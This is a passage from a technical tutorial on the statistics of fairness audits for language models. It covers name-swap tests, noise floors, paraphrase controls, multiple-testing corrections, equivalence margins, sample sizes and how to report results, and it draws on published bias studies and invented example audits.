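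Mixed-effects models make stronger assumptions than rank tests, usually including that template and name effects are normally distributed. They also can't estimate the variation between names well from only three or four names. A simpler check is to average each name's scores over all the templates and shuffle the group labels among the names. With two groups of five names, the labels can be assigned in 252 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.008. With three names per group, there are only 20 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.1.

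Both approaches assume that the names resemble a random sample, but auditors usually pick names strongly linked to one group. Results from such a list may overstate the gap for people whose names are less clearly linked to their group.

The triage audit shows how easy it is to overlook repeated names as a source of dependence. Young and Matthews drew the patients' names from eight lists (two genders by four ethnic groups) of 20 names each. With at most 160 names for 18,692 paired descriptions, each name appears more than a hundred times on average. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the pairs, so they don't account for how the results would vary with another set of names. Young and Matthews handled a smaller source of dependence well. Forty-one hospital visits had entered the sample twice, and removing the affected descriptions left the rates of changed answers the same to one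 decimal place.

### 378 answers to 14 questions

Guidetti and Ryan (2026), in *From Minds to Models*, put 14 questions, such as "Describe a brave leader", to three GPT models. Each question came in nine versions, eight naming a racial category and one naming none. Each model answered each version once, which gave 378 answers, and software scored their sentiment from −1 to 1. An analysis of variance showed a small effect of race (p = 0.042), which was no longer statistically significant when they repeated the analysis on ranks (p = 0.145). They point out that both the analysis of variance and a follow-up t-test treat the 378 answers as independent, although the answers come from the same 14 questions.

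The published figures suggest that the answers are strongly dependent. In an analysis of variance, the F statistic should be near 1 when there is no effect and the answers are independent. In the test of whether the race effect differed between models, F was only 0.23, and independent answers would give a value that low about once in a thousand times. F was probably this low because the three models scored similarly on the same prompt, with a correlation of roughly 0.77. At that correlation, three answers to the same prompt contain about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

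The p-value of 0.042 could be too small or too large. Every racial category used the same 14 questions, and the analysis also ignored this matching, which makes the test less sensitive. The two errors work in opposite directions, and the published figures don't show which is larger. A better analysis would average the three models' scores for each prompt and run a Friedman test on the resulting table of 14 questions by nine versions.

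Even a correct test would not explain why the scores differ. Average sentiment was 0.60 for the European versions, 0.28 for the Indigenous Australian ones and 0.27 for the Middle Eastern ones. Guidetti and Ryan acknowledge that a low score may reflect the history a question brings up rather than the model's attitude. An accurate account of an Indigenous Australian leader may have to mention dispossession, which the software would score as negative.

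### Noise between runs

In the triage audit, the changes that remained after removing the name, age and gender are probably noise, since both texts in a pair should then be identical. The ratio again compares the pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level with those in which the man did:

| Model | Changed after swapping gender and name | Changed with details removed | Ratio after swapping | Ratio with details removed |
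|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute changes in up to 5% of pairs to chance, and concluded that all five models were sensitive to gender. The rate of changes does not support that conclusion for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, because these models changed their answers about as often, or more often, when the texts were identical. The comparison isn't perfect, since a model may be less stable when it has less information about the patient.

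DeepSeek still has the clearest gender bias of the five. After the swap, about 765 changes gave the woman the less urgent level and about 355 gave it to the man. With the details removed, the changes split evenly. Noise is equally likely to move an answer either way, so it cannot explain a ratio of 2.15. A major advantage of tests that use the direction of the changes, such as McNemar's and Wilcoxon's, is that noise doesn't produce false alarms if the runs are independent, although it does make the tests less sensitive.

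A measure of effect size that ignores direction needs a noise floor, which is the average value it takes when there is no real effect. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models fill in a Lithuanian workplace questionnaire as if they were particular employees, then changed one detail in each of 100 employee profiles. They measured the effect as the absolute value of the average score change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. By running the same profiles repeatedly, they found that noise alone produces an average of about 0.09, close to the 0.08 that theory predicts for 100 normally distributed changes with no real effect.

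Changing the gender had an average effect of 0.17, much smaller than the 1.07 from changing whether the employee was a manager. For gender, seven of the 37 models were below the floor. A result above the floor is weak evidence of an effect in any single model, because the floor is an average and noise alone will exceed it fairly often. An auditor should instead compare each model with the top 5% of results from repeated runs.

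The same method works for comparing languages. When 30 of the simulated employees answered in English instead of Lithuanian, the average score on an item moved by 0.26 points, about five times the noise of 0.05 points between two runs in the same language.

### Comparing the swap with other edits

Repeated runs measure how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. But the answers may also change with any rewording, even one unrelated to demographic groups. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each demographic edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens.

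A small DeepSeek model answered 919 medical questions in which the patient's gender should not matter. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers, and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, a difference that was not significant. For a larger model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a difference that was significant at the 5% level but still small.

Matching the size of the edits matters because bigger edits change more answers. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens that a paraphrase changed from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one question rose from 6% to 14%. A one-word gender swap would therefore look harmless if it were compared with a paraphrase of the whole text.

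They then repeated part of an earlier study that had found two Llama models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They used 100 patient descriptions and ran 120 tests, covering both models, three yes/no questions about care, four kinds of edit and five measures of change. Only five tests were significant after correction, all for adding colourful language in the smaller model. Those five results are the least reliable, because the paraphrases often changed fewer tokens than the colourful rewrites they were meant to match.

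Measuring noise between runs alone would not have been enough. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated runs of the same prompt, but only two of those 14 also showed more change than the paraphrases did. Part of the drop from 14 to two may come from the tests, because the comparison with repeated runs used a different measure and a standard that was easier to meet.

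Most of these tests check whether the demographic edit changes answers more than a paraphrase does, not whether the model favours a group. Suppose a paraphrase changes 40 of the 400 invented decisions, including 20 of the 44 that the name swap changed. The name swap alone changed 24 decisions and the paraphrase alone changed 20, so a McNemar test finds no significant difference in how often they change decisions (p = 0.55). But 30 of the 44 changes from the name swap favour group A, which general sensitivity to wording would not explain unless wording changes also tended to push decisions in one direction.

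Some of the negative results in *Compared to What?* are weaker than they look because the measures used ignored direction. In one test, a Llama model recommended high-stakes decisions such as loans for people described by race, gender and age. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a "yes" by an average of 1.00 over 70 scenarios. Yang and colleagues found this indistinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase. But their measures would give the same result if every scenario shifted one unit towards "yes" as if paraphrases moved half the answers up and half down by the same amount.

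Where they did test direction, they found clear bias. Two Qwen models classified 4,472 short biographies as describing a professor or a nurse. Changing a man's biography into a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, and the reverse change raised it. Editing in both directions is a good control, because a shift caused by editing in general would affect both sets alike and cancel out. The gender swap changed the final answer more often than a paraphrase did, but by less than one percentage point, so an audit of the final answers alone could easily have missed the bias.

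Yang and colleagues note that rewording a medical description can change its emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. When that happens, a paraphrase used as a control has a real effect of its own, and the demographic edit has to exceed it. In a template audit, replacing one name with another from the same group is often a better control because it changes only the word that the demographic edit changes.

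### Separating the name from the gender

Young and Matthews ran this control on two models. Besides swapping the name and gender together, they swapped only the gender, and they replaced the name with another of the same gender and ethnic group:

| Edit | Gemini: answers changed | Gemini: ratio | DeepSeek: answers changed | DeepSeek: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 11.7% | 1.34 | 12.0% | 2.15 |
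| Gender only | 19.2% | 1.00 | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name only | 18.5% | 0.82 | 9.9% | 1.02 |

For DeepSeek, replacing the name with another of the same kind changed nearly as many answers as the full swap, but the changes didn't consistently favor one direction. Changing only the gender words did shift answers in one direction, and the shift was stronger when the name changed too, possibly because changing only the gender creates odd combinations such as "Keisha, 59-year-old male", which may weaken the effect.

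Changing one detail altered more of Gemini's answers than changing both, which is puzzling. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name and gender reinforce each other and stabilize the answers. A simpler explanation is that they ran the original descriptions through one hosting service and the two single edits through another. The number of outputs shows that they did not rerun all the originals on the second service. Some of the changes may therefore come from the switch, and the 0.4% noise rate they measured within the second service would not reveal this. Rerunning the unedited descriptions there would have shown how many answers changed without any edit. It is safest to run all versions of an item on the same service, at about the same time and in random order.

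### Unusual wording

Sometimes the template creates a gap between groups. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) tested models on sentences that name a race, such as "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons". They trained models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families to label text as positive, neutral or negative, then compared the errors for six racial groups. On one of their three sets of templates, most models wrongly labelled sentences about White people as negative more often than the average for all groups, and all of the models wrongly labelled them as positive less often than average.

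Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are biased against White people. English text usually mentions race when a person is not White and leaves it out otherwise, a pattern linguists call markedness. "Black president" is a common phrase, while "White president" is rare because writers just say "president". The templates may therefore contain unusual text for one group only, and this may cause the errors.

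The pattern also appeared when they prompted models without further training, so the training step is unlikely to be the cause. But they did not test the explanation directly, for example by measuring how unusual each sentence was. Sentences about African Americans often had similar errors, although text commonly states that group's race. Alternatively, sentences containing "White" or "Black" as a race may often come from discussions of racism, which would give both words negative associations.

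Their confidence intervals come from five training runs of each model, so they show that the pattern would probably recur if someone retrained the same model, but not that it would recur with other templates. The pattern also varied a great deal between models. The gap between the highest and lowest group rates of false negative labels averaged 21 percentage points for Llama-2-13B and 2 points for the newer Llama-3-8B.

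A significance test cannot detect this problem, because unusual wording shifts the scores in a consistent direction, just as bias would. An auditor can add a version of each sentence that doesn't mention race, or signal the group through names instead of adjectives, although names also differ in rarity and in the age and social class associated with them. Real texts whose authors have stated their race avoid artificial wording, but they aren't matched, so the auditor would have to use tests for unmatched data.

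## Judging the result: many tests, size of difference and null findings

An audit that covers several models, topics and groups can run hundreds of tests, and some will usually be significant by chance. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, ran 720. They told four language models to take on a persona, such as a migrant or a Hispanic person, and asked each one 100 multiple-choice questions in each of 18 subjects. They then used McNemar's test to compare the correct answers of each pair of personas within the same category: male and female, four ethnicities, and three types of migrant (expatriate, migrant and refugee). There were ten pairs for each model and subject. Five of the 720 differences were significant, and two remained so after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests.

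### Fewer false alarms than expected

If the personas made no difference and every test gave a false alarm exactly 5% of the time, about 36 of the 720 tests would be significant. Five is far fewer. The likely reason is that changing the persona rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, which left few discordant pairs. The exact version of McNemar's test then gives fewer false alarms:

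| Discordant questions in each test | False-alarm rate | Expected false alarms in 720 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 0% | 0 |
| 8 | 0.8% | 6 |
| 10 | 2.1% | 15 |
| 20 | 4.1% | 30 |

The published accuracies fit this explanation. In the eight high-school subjects, Qwen 2.5 Plus's scores never differed by more than two questions between personas of the same kind, so none of those 80 tests could have been significant in any version of the test. Sorokovikova and colleagues do mark a result as significant in college medicine, where Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 37 questions correctly as a migrant, 31 as an expatriate and 30 as a refugee. In an exact test, the migrant persona's seven-question lead over the refugee persona is significant only if at most nine questions were discordant.

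The two results that stayed significant after correction are weak evidence too. Sorokovikova and colleagues counted only the pairs within each kind of persona, so they multiplied the p-values by one, three or six. This leaves 216 separate sets of tests, each with up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, so up to about 11 sets could contain one. Correcting for all 720 tests would require a p-value below 0.00007, which the exact test can reach only with at least 15 discordant questions. The conclusion that the persona had no consistent effect on accuracy is reasonable, but testing each subject separately made a small effect hard to find. Pooling all 1,800 questions would have reduced the number of tests to 40 and given each one much more power, provided that a persona didn't help in some subjects and hurt in others.

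Finding more significant results than expected by chance can also point to a real effect. When Sorokovikova and colleagues asked the models what salary a user should request, 111 of 400 comparisons between personas were significant, against about 20 expected by chance. This check is only rough, because tests that share a persona or a prompt tend to be significant together.

### Family-wise error and false discoveries

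The Bonferroni and Holm corrections limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false alarms among the significant results. If an audit has 100 significant results and a false discovery rate of 5%, about five of those results would be false alarms.

To apply the procedure at the 5% level, the auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with 0.05 × i/m. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is at or below its threshold and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. In an invented audit with ten comparisons, four have p-values of 0.09 or more, and the other six are as follows:

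| Position | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

Six comparisons are significant without correction, five with Benjamini-Hochberg and two with Holm. The p-value of 0.016 is above its own Benjamini-Hochberg threshold but is still significant under that method, because a larger p-value meets its own threshold.

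*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) compared audit methods on data with planted biases. Holm's correction flagged almost the same cases as Bonferroni's. Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted biases, but a much smaller share of its flags were correct. Its guarantee also depends on valid p-values and on tests that are independent or positively related in a particular way.

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2024) choose which error rate to control based on the audit's purpose. An auditor who flags groups for further investigation can tolerate a few false flags, so controlling the false discovery rate is enough. For certifying that a model performs acceptably for a group, they control the family-wise error rate, because a false certificate can leave a harmful model in use. Accusing a named company arguably requires this stricter control too, since a single false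 accusation can do damage.

### Which tests belong together

A correction depends on the family, the set of tests it covers. A family should include every test that could have supported the same claim. If an auditor would report bias after finding it in any of nine topics, the tests for all nine belong in one family, even if the headline mentions only one topic.

In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) asked three models for advice in Spanish on nine topics, introducing the user with a Chilean name that suggested a gender and, in one experiment, high or low social status. To find words that a model used more for one group, they tested each word and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction within each comparison. Because they did not correct across topics, models and measures, they treat patterns across topics, such as the relatively consistent differences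 in employment advice, as descriptive evidence only. For future audits, they recommend choosing the measures in advance and using a hierarchical correction, which tests broad questions first and examines the details only where the broad test is significant.

Their caution is justified. Apart from the word tests, the audit has twelve measures, including sentence length, hedging and sentiment. Across nine topics and three models, that allows up to 324 tests for social status alone, and about 16 of them would be significant by chance.

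The clearest result might survive a correction for all the tests. GPT-4o mini's employment advice was more positive for high-status names by 0.48 standard deviations. With about 350 answers, this would give a p-value near 0.00001 if the answers were independent. But every high-status woman is called Agustina and every low-status woman Nayareth, and the men are all called Agustín or Byron. Only the surnames vary, so the difference could come from these four first names. Qwen-2.5 favoured the low-status names.

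A broad family can also make real differences harder to detect. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five models job applications, credit files and emergency cases that differed only in the person's name. They planned 36 comparisons, covering three fields, four groups and three ways of asking (a rating, a yes/no decision and a ranking), and none was significant after Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all 36. In lending, however, the models rated applications with Black names 0.045 points higher on a 5-point scale (95% interval 0.016 to 0.074). The p-value works out at about 0.003, which would have been significant in a family of the four comparisons on lending ratings. Because they fixed the family in advance, the stricter result stands, but the estimate and interval are still worth reporting.

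Tests that can hardly reach significance also make a correction stricter for the others. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) compared each of seven patient identities with a white man across 24 model configurations. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Of these, 672 used only six medical cases, so their p-values could not be lower than 2/64, or 0.031. These 672 could have remained significant only if more than 860 of the 1,386 comparisons had p-values that low. Correcting them separately would have roughly doubled the threshold for the smallest p-value among the other 714, which used 50 cases.

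### Significance and size

Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (2021), compared significance tests with measures of the size of bias. They trained two sentiment classifiers, one with two labels and one with three, and tested them on 60 sentence templates for each attribute, such as religion or disability. For each template, they averaged the probability of a positive label over all the words for a group. They used the Wilcoxon test to compare female with male names and the Friedman test for attributes with more than two groups. Four of the results were:

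| Attribute | p-value, two labels | p-value, three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Female and male names | 0.87 | 0.000003 |
| Age | 0.049 | 0.00000005 |
| Nationality | 0.016 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Disability | 9.7 × 10⁻³¹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

Czarnowska and colleagues divided nationality into six groups of countries by economic output. It was the least affected attribute on their measures of the size of the difference, but its p-value for the three-label classifier was tiny. They conclude that the classifier probably treats the groups differently, but that a significance test does not measure how large the difference is.

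The p-values are also a poor guide to how consistent the differences were. If the p-values come from the usual chi-squared approximation with 60 blocks, Kendall's W for the three-label classifier was about 0.25 for nationality and 0.33 for disability. The orderings of the groups were almost equally consistent, even though the p-values differ by a factor of about 10³⁰.

A p-value gets smaller as an audit gets larger because the standard error shrinks. The standard error of an average gap is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the gaps and n is the number of items. Four times as many items therefore halve it. Suppose a model's average gap is half a point on a 100-point scale and the gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points:

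| Items | Standard error | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −1.5 to 2.5 |
| 1,600 | 0.25 | 0.046 | 0.0 to 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.0000006 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

The gap is the same in every row, and the largest audit gives the clearest evidence that it is small. McNemar's statistic likewise grows in proportion to the number of pairs if the share of discordant pairs and their split stay the same.

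Whether a half-point gap matters depends on how people use the score. It may be harmless in a rough summary of reviews but not in a ranking of job applicants with nearly equal scores. An auditor should therefore express the gap as a practical consequence, such as the number of extra rejections per 1,000 applicants.

### Testing for equivalence

A non-significant result can come from a fair model or from a small audit. In the invented comparison, model 2's acceptance rate was 2.5 percentage points higher for applications with A names than for those with B names (p = 0.10, 95% interval −0.5 to 5.5 points). The data are compatible with no gap and also with a gap larger than model 1's estimated 4 points, so they establish neither bias nor fairness.

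To show that any gap is small, the auditor needs an equivalence test. This requires a margin, the largest acceptable gap, which is 3 points in this example. The null hypothesis is now that the gap is at least 3 points in either direction. Two one-sided tests check whether the gap is below 3 and whether it is above −3, and the model passes only if both are significant.

For model 2, the standard error is 1.54 points. The estimate is 5.5 points above the lower limit, which gives a p-value of 0.0002, but only 0.5 points below the upper limit, which gives a p-value of 0.37, so the model fails. The auditor can get the same result by checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −3 and 3. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests uses a 5% level.

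An equivalence test and an ordinary test can give any combination of results. The table adds two larger invented audits with 4,000 applications each:

| Audit | Changes favouring A and B | Gap in points | McNemar p-value | 90% interval | Within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30 and 14 | 4.0 | 0.016 | 1.29 to 6.71 | Not shown |
| Model 2 | 24 and 14 | 2.5 | 0.10 | −0.03 to 5.03 | Not shown |
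| Model 3 | 250 and 190 | 1.5 | 0.004 | 0.64 to 2.36 | Yes |
| Model 4 | 215 and 225 | −0.25 | 0.63 | −1.11 to 0.61 | Yes |

Model 3 has a real gap that is within the margin. Failing an equivalence test does not show that a gap exceeds the margin. Showing that would take a one-sided test in the other direction, which gives a p-value of 0.27 for model 1.

The choice of null hypothesis determines who benefits from a small audit. If the null hypothesis is that there is no disparity, as in an ordinary test, a company could improve its chance of passing by supplying little data. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends equivalence testing for regulatory audits because it requires the company to provide evidence that any disparity is within tolerance. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) suggests that outside auditors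 use the null hypothesis that the disparity is within tolerance, since rejecting it shows unfairness. The tutorial also notes that a company's internal auditors may prefer to reverse the hypotheses so they can conclude the model is fair.

For scores, the auditor can apply the same rule to the 90% interval around the Hodges-Lehmann estimate. But as with McNemar's test, changes in opposite directions can cancel out, so a model can pass an equivalence test of the average gap despite large gaps on individual items.

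### Choosing the margin

In the pain audit, Young and Matthews used a margin of one point on a 0-to-10 scale of pain severity, half the two-point change that doctors consider important. They concede that this margin may be too generous for comparing groups, because the two-point figure comes from changes within individual patients with chronic pain. They therefore also tried margins of half a point and a quarter of a point. On 50 published cases, 237 of the 238 differences in severity were within a quarter of a point.

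The results for opioids were less precise. An initial study of four models and six cases could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid, and the paper describes this as no detected difference rather than proof of none. Its main margin for these decisions was 10 points, which seems too wide. The paper cites a study of emergency departments in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, so a model could come close to reproducing that disparity and still pass. The paper's additional margin of 5 points is more useful.

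Vohra and Ravikiran took their equivalence margins from an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, in which models rated Black applicants 0.090 points higher. Their own estimate for hiring was 0.047 points. It narrowly passed the equivalence test, with an upper bound of 0.084, and its 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.092 excludes zero. The gap is therefore probably smaller than the published one, but the test does not show that it is negligible.

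The benchmark's largest disparity in rankings was 0.067 positions. The first hiring sample could rule out only penalties for Black applicants above 0.174 positions. Vohra and Ravikiran then collected 12,000 more ranked applications, which lowered that limit to 0.052. They disclose that they decided to collect more after seeing the first result. Their data on lending and emergency cases were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of 0.067.

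They also checked the method by adding artificial disparities to the emergency rankings. The analysis estimated an artificial disparity of 0.50 positions as 0.48, and one of 0.10 as 0.08. The interval around the smaller estimate included zero, so the check doesn't show that the audit could reliably detect disparities of the size in dispute. Adding an artificial disparity is still a good way to find errors in an audit's code or design.

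*Relative Bias* (2025) sets the margin as a multiple of the standard deviation of other models' average bias scores. This can show whether a model is unusual, but not whether it is fair. The margin widens as the other models differ more from one another, and the comparison doesn't detect a bias that all the models share.

The auditor can also leave the judgement to the reader by reporting the smallest margin that the data would support, which is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether language models can report on their own computation, does this because its sample of over 11,000 pairs would make even trivial effects significant. The smallest margin is 5.03 points for model 2 and 1.11 points for model 4.

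### How many items an audit needs

For McNemar's test, the power depends on the number of discordant pairs and how unevenly they split. If a share p of them favours group A, the number needed for 80% power at the 5% level is approximately

(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

For a 60/40 split this gives 194 discordant pairs. If 10% of all pairs are discordant, the audit needs about 1,940 pairs. Model 2's audit had only 38 discordant pairs, and a test on that many would detect a 60/40 split less than a quarter of the time.

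A 60/40 split of 10% of the pairs is a gap of 2 percentage points. A model that changes more of its answers at random needs a larger audit to detect the same gap:

| Discordant share of all pairs | Split that gives a 2-point gap | Discordant pairs needed | Total pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70/30 | 47 | 940 |
| 10% | 60/40 | 194 | 1,940 |
| 20% | 55/45 | 783 | 3,915 |

A small pilot can estimate the share of pairs that are discordant. Correcting for multiple tests increases the number of discordant pairs needed. With ten comparisons and a Bonferroni correction, detecting a 60/40 split requires about 330 discordant pairs instead of 194.

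Showing equivalence can take even more data. If 10% of pairs are discordant and the true gap is zero, about 950 pairs give an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within 3 points. A 1-point margin takes about 8,600 pairs. The number also rises steeply if the true gap is not zero. With a true gap of 1.5 points, the 3-point margin takes about 2,700 pairs.

For scores, a paired t-test needs about 7.85 × (s/d)² items to detect an average gap of d, where s is the standard deviation of the gaps. In the ten invented templates, the gaps between groups A and B have a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so detecting a 2-point gap would take about 36 templates. The Wilcoxon test needs slightly more if the gaps are normally distributed. The formula also slightly underestimates the number needed in small samples, so a few extra templates are sensible with either test.

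Comparing unmatched groups of real people usually takes far more data, and Singh and colleagues give formulas for this case. An auditor would need about 16,800 people to detect a difference between acceptance rates of 70% and 68%. The best split makes each group's size proportional to its standard deviation. Comparing error rates takes still more data because only some people count towards each rate. In an example with income predictions, comparing how often the model correctly identified positive cases took about 1.6 times as many people as comparing how often it predicted a positive outcome.

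Multiplying an audit's standard error by 2.8 gives the smallest gap the audit had an 80% chance of detecting. For model 2 this is 4.3 points, so the audit was likely to miss a gap of 2 or 3 points.

### Auditing many subgroups at once

A model can treat women and men equally overall and still disadvantage young women. Checking every combination of race, sex and age produces dozens of overlapping groups, some of them very small. Cherian and Candès use the bootstrap to give intervals that hold for all of these groups at once.

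The auditor first calculates how far the model's performance in each group is from a target, such as the average for everyone. The auditor then uses a bootstrap, drawing several hundred new datasets by sampling people with replacement and recalculating the results in each. For each new dataset, the auditor measures how far each group's result has moved from the original, rescales these deviations so that small groups don't dominate, and records the largest. The 95th percentile of these largest deviations determines the width of the confidence intervals. Groups that share members tend to have correlated errors. The bootstrap accounts for this but a Bonferroni correction doesn't, so Bonferroni is usually stricter than necessary.

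Cherian and Candès applied their methods to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. They looked for groups in which the tool wrongly labelled people as high-risk at least 5 percentage points more often than average, and controlled the false discovery rate at 10%. They flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. The well-known disparity for African-American defendants was concentrated among younger people.

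Cherian and Candès also examined how often people labelled high-risk reoffended. The company behind COMPAS had argued that this rate was no lower for African-American defendants than for white defendants. They confirmed this overall with 90% confidence. When they constructed intervals for 58 subgroups at once, they could confirm it for several African-American subgroups but not all.

The intervals are approximate and need a reasonably large sample. In one simulation, the method issued at least one false certificate in 17% of trials with 400 people, compared with the intended 10%. With 1,600 people, the rate was 9.5%.

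These data are unmatched, but the method also suits a counterfactual audit. The auditor can use the gap for each application as the measure of performance, define the groups by type of job, and resample whole applications, keeping all versions of each one together. This could reveal a model that favours different demographic groups for different types of job.

### What to report

A report should allow readers to repeat the test and judge the size of the gap. The table shows the essential details for groups A and B in the two main invented audits:

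| Detail | Scores for ten templates | Decisions on 400 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Template, scored once per group | Application, judged once per group |
| Counts | 8 gaps favour A, 2 favour B, none are zero | 250 accepted under both names, 106 rejected under both, 30 accepted only as A, 14 only as B |
| Test and version | Wilcoxon, exact, two-sided | McNemar, chi-squared without continuity correction, two-sided |
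| Rule for zeros | Drop them | Unchanged decisions do not affect the test |
| Correction | Holm, for three pairs of groups | Holm, for three pairs of groups |
| p-value before and after correction | 0.014 and 0.027 | 0.016 and 0.032 |
| Effect size | Hodges-Lehmann estimate of 5.0 points | 4.0 percentage points |
| 95% interval | 1.5 to 8.0 points | 0.8 to 7.2 percentage points |

The auditor should also list every comparison in the audit, including those that were not significant, and say which were planned in advance. For an equivalence test, the report should state the margin and the reason for choosing it. If the model refused some requests or gave unusable answers, the report should say how many times this happened for each group.

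Each interval in the table covers one comparison, while the corrected p-values account for all three. An auditor can use a 98.3% confidence level for each interval so that all three hold together. For the 400 applications, this widens the interval, which then runs from 0.1 to 7.9 percentage points.
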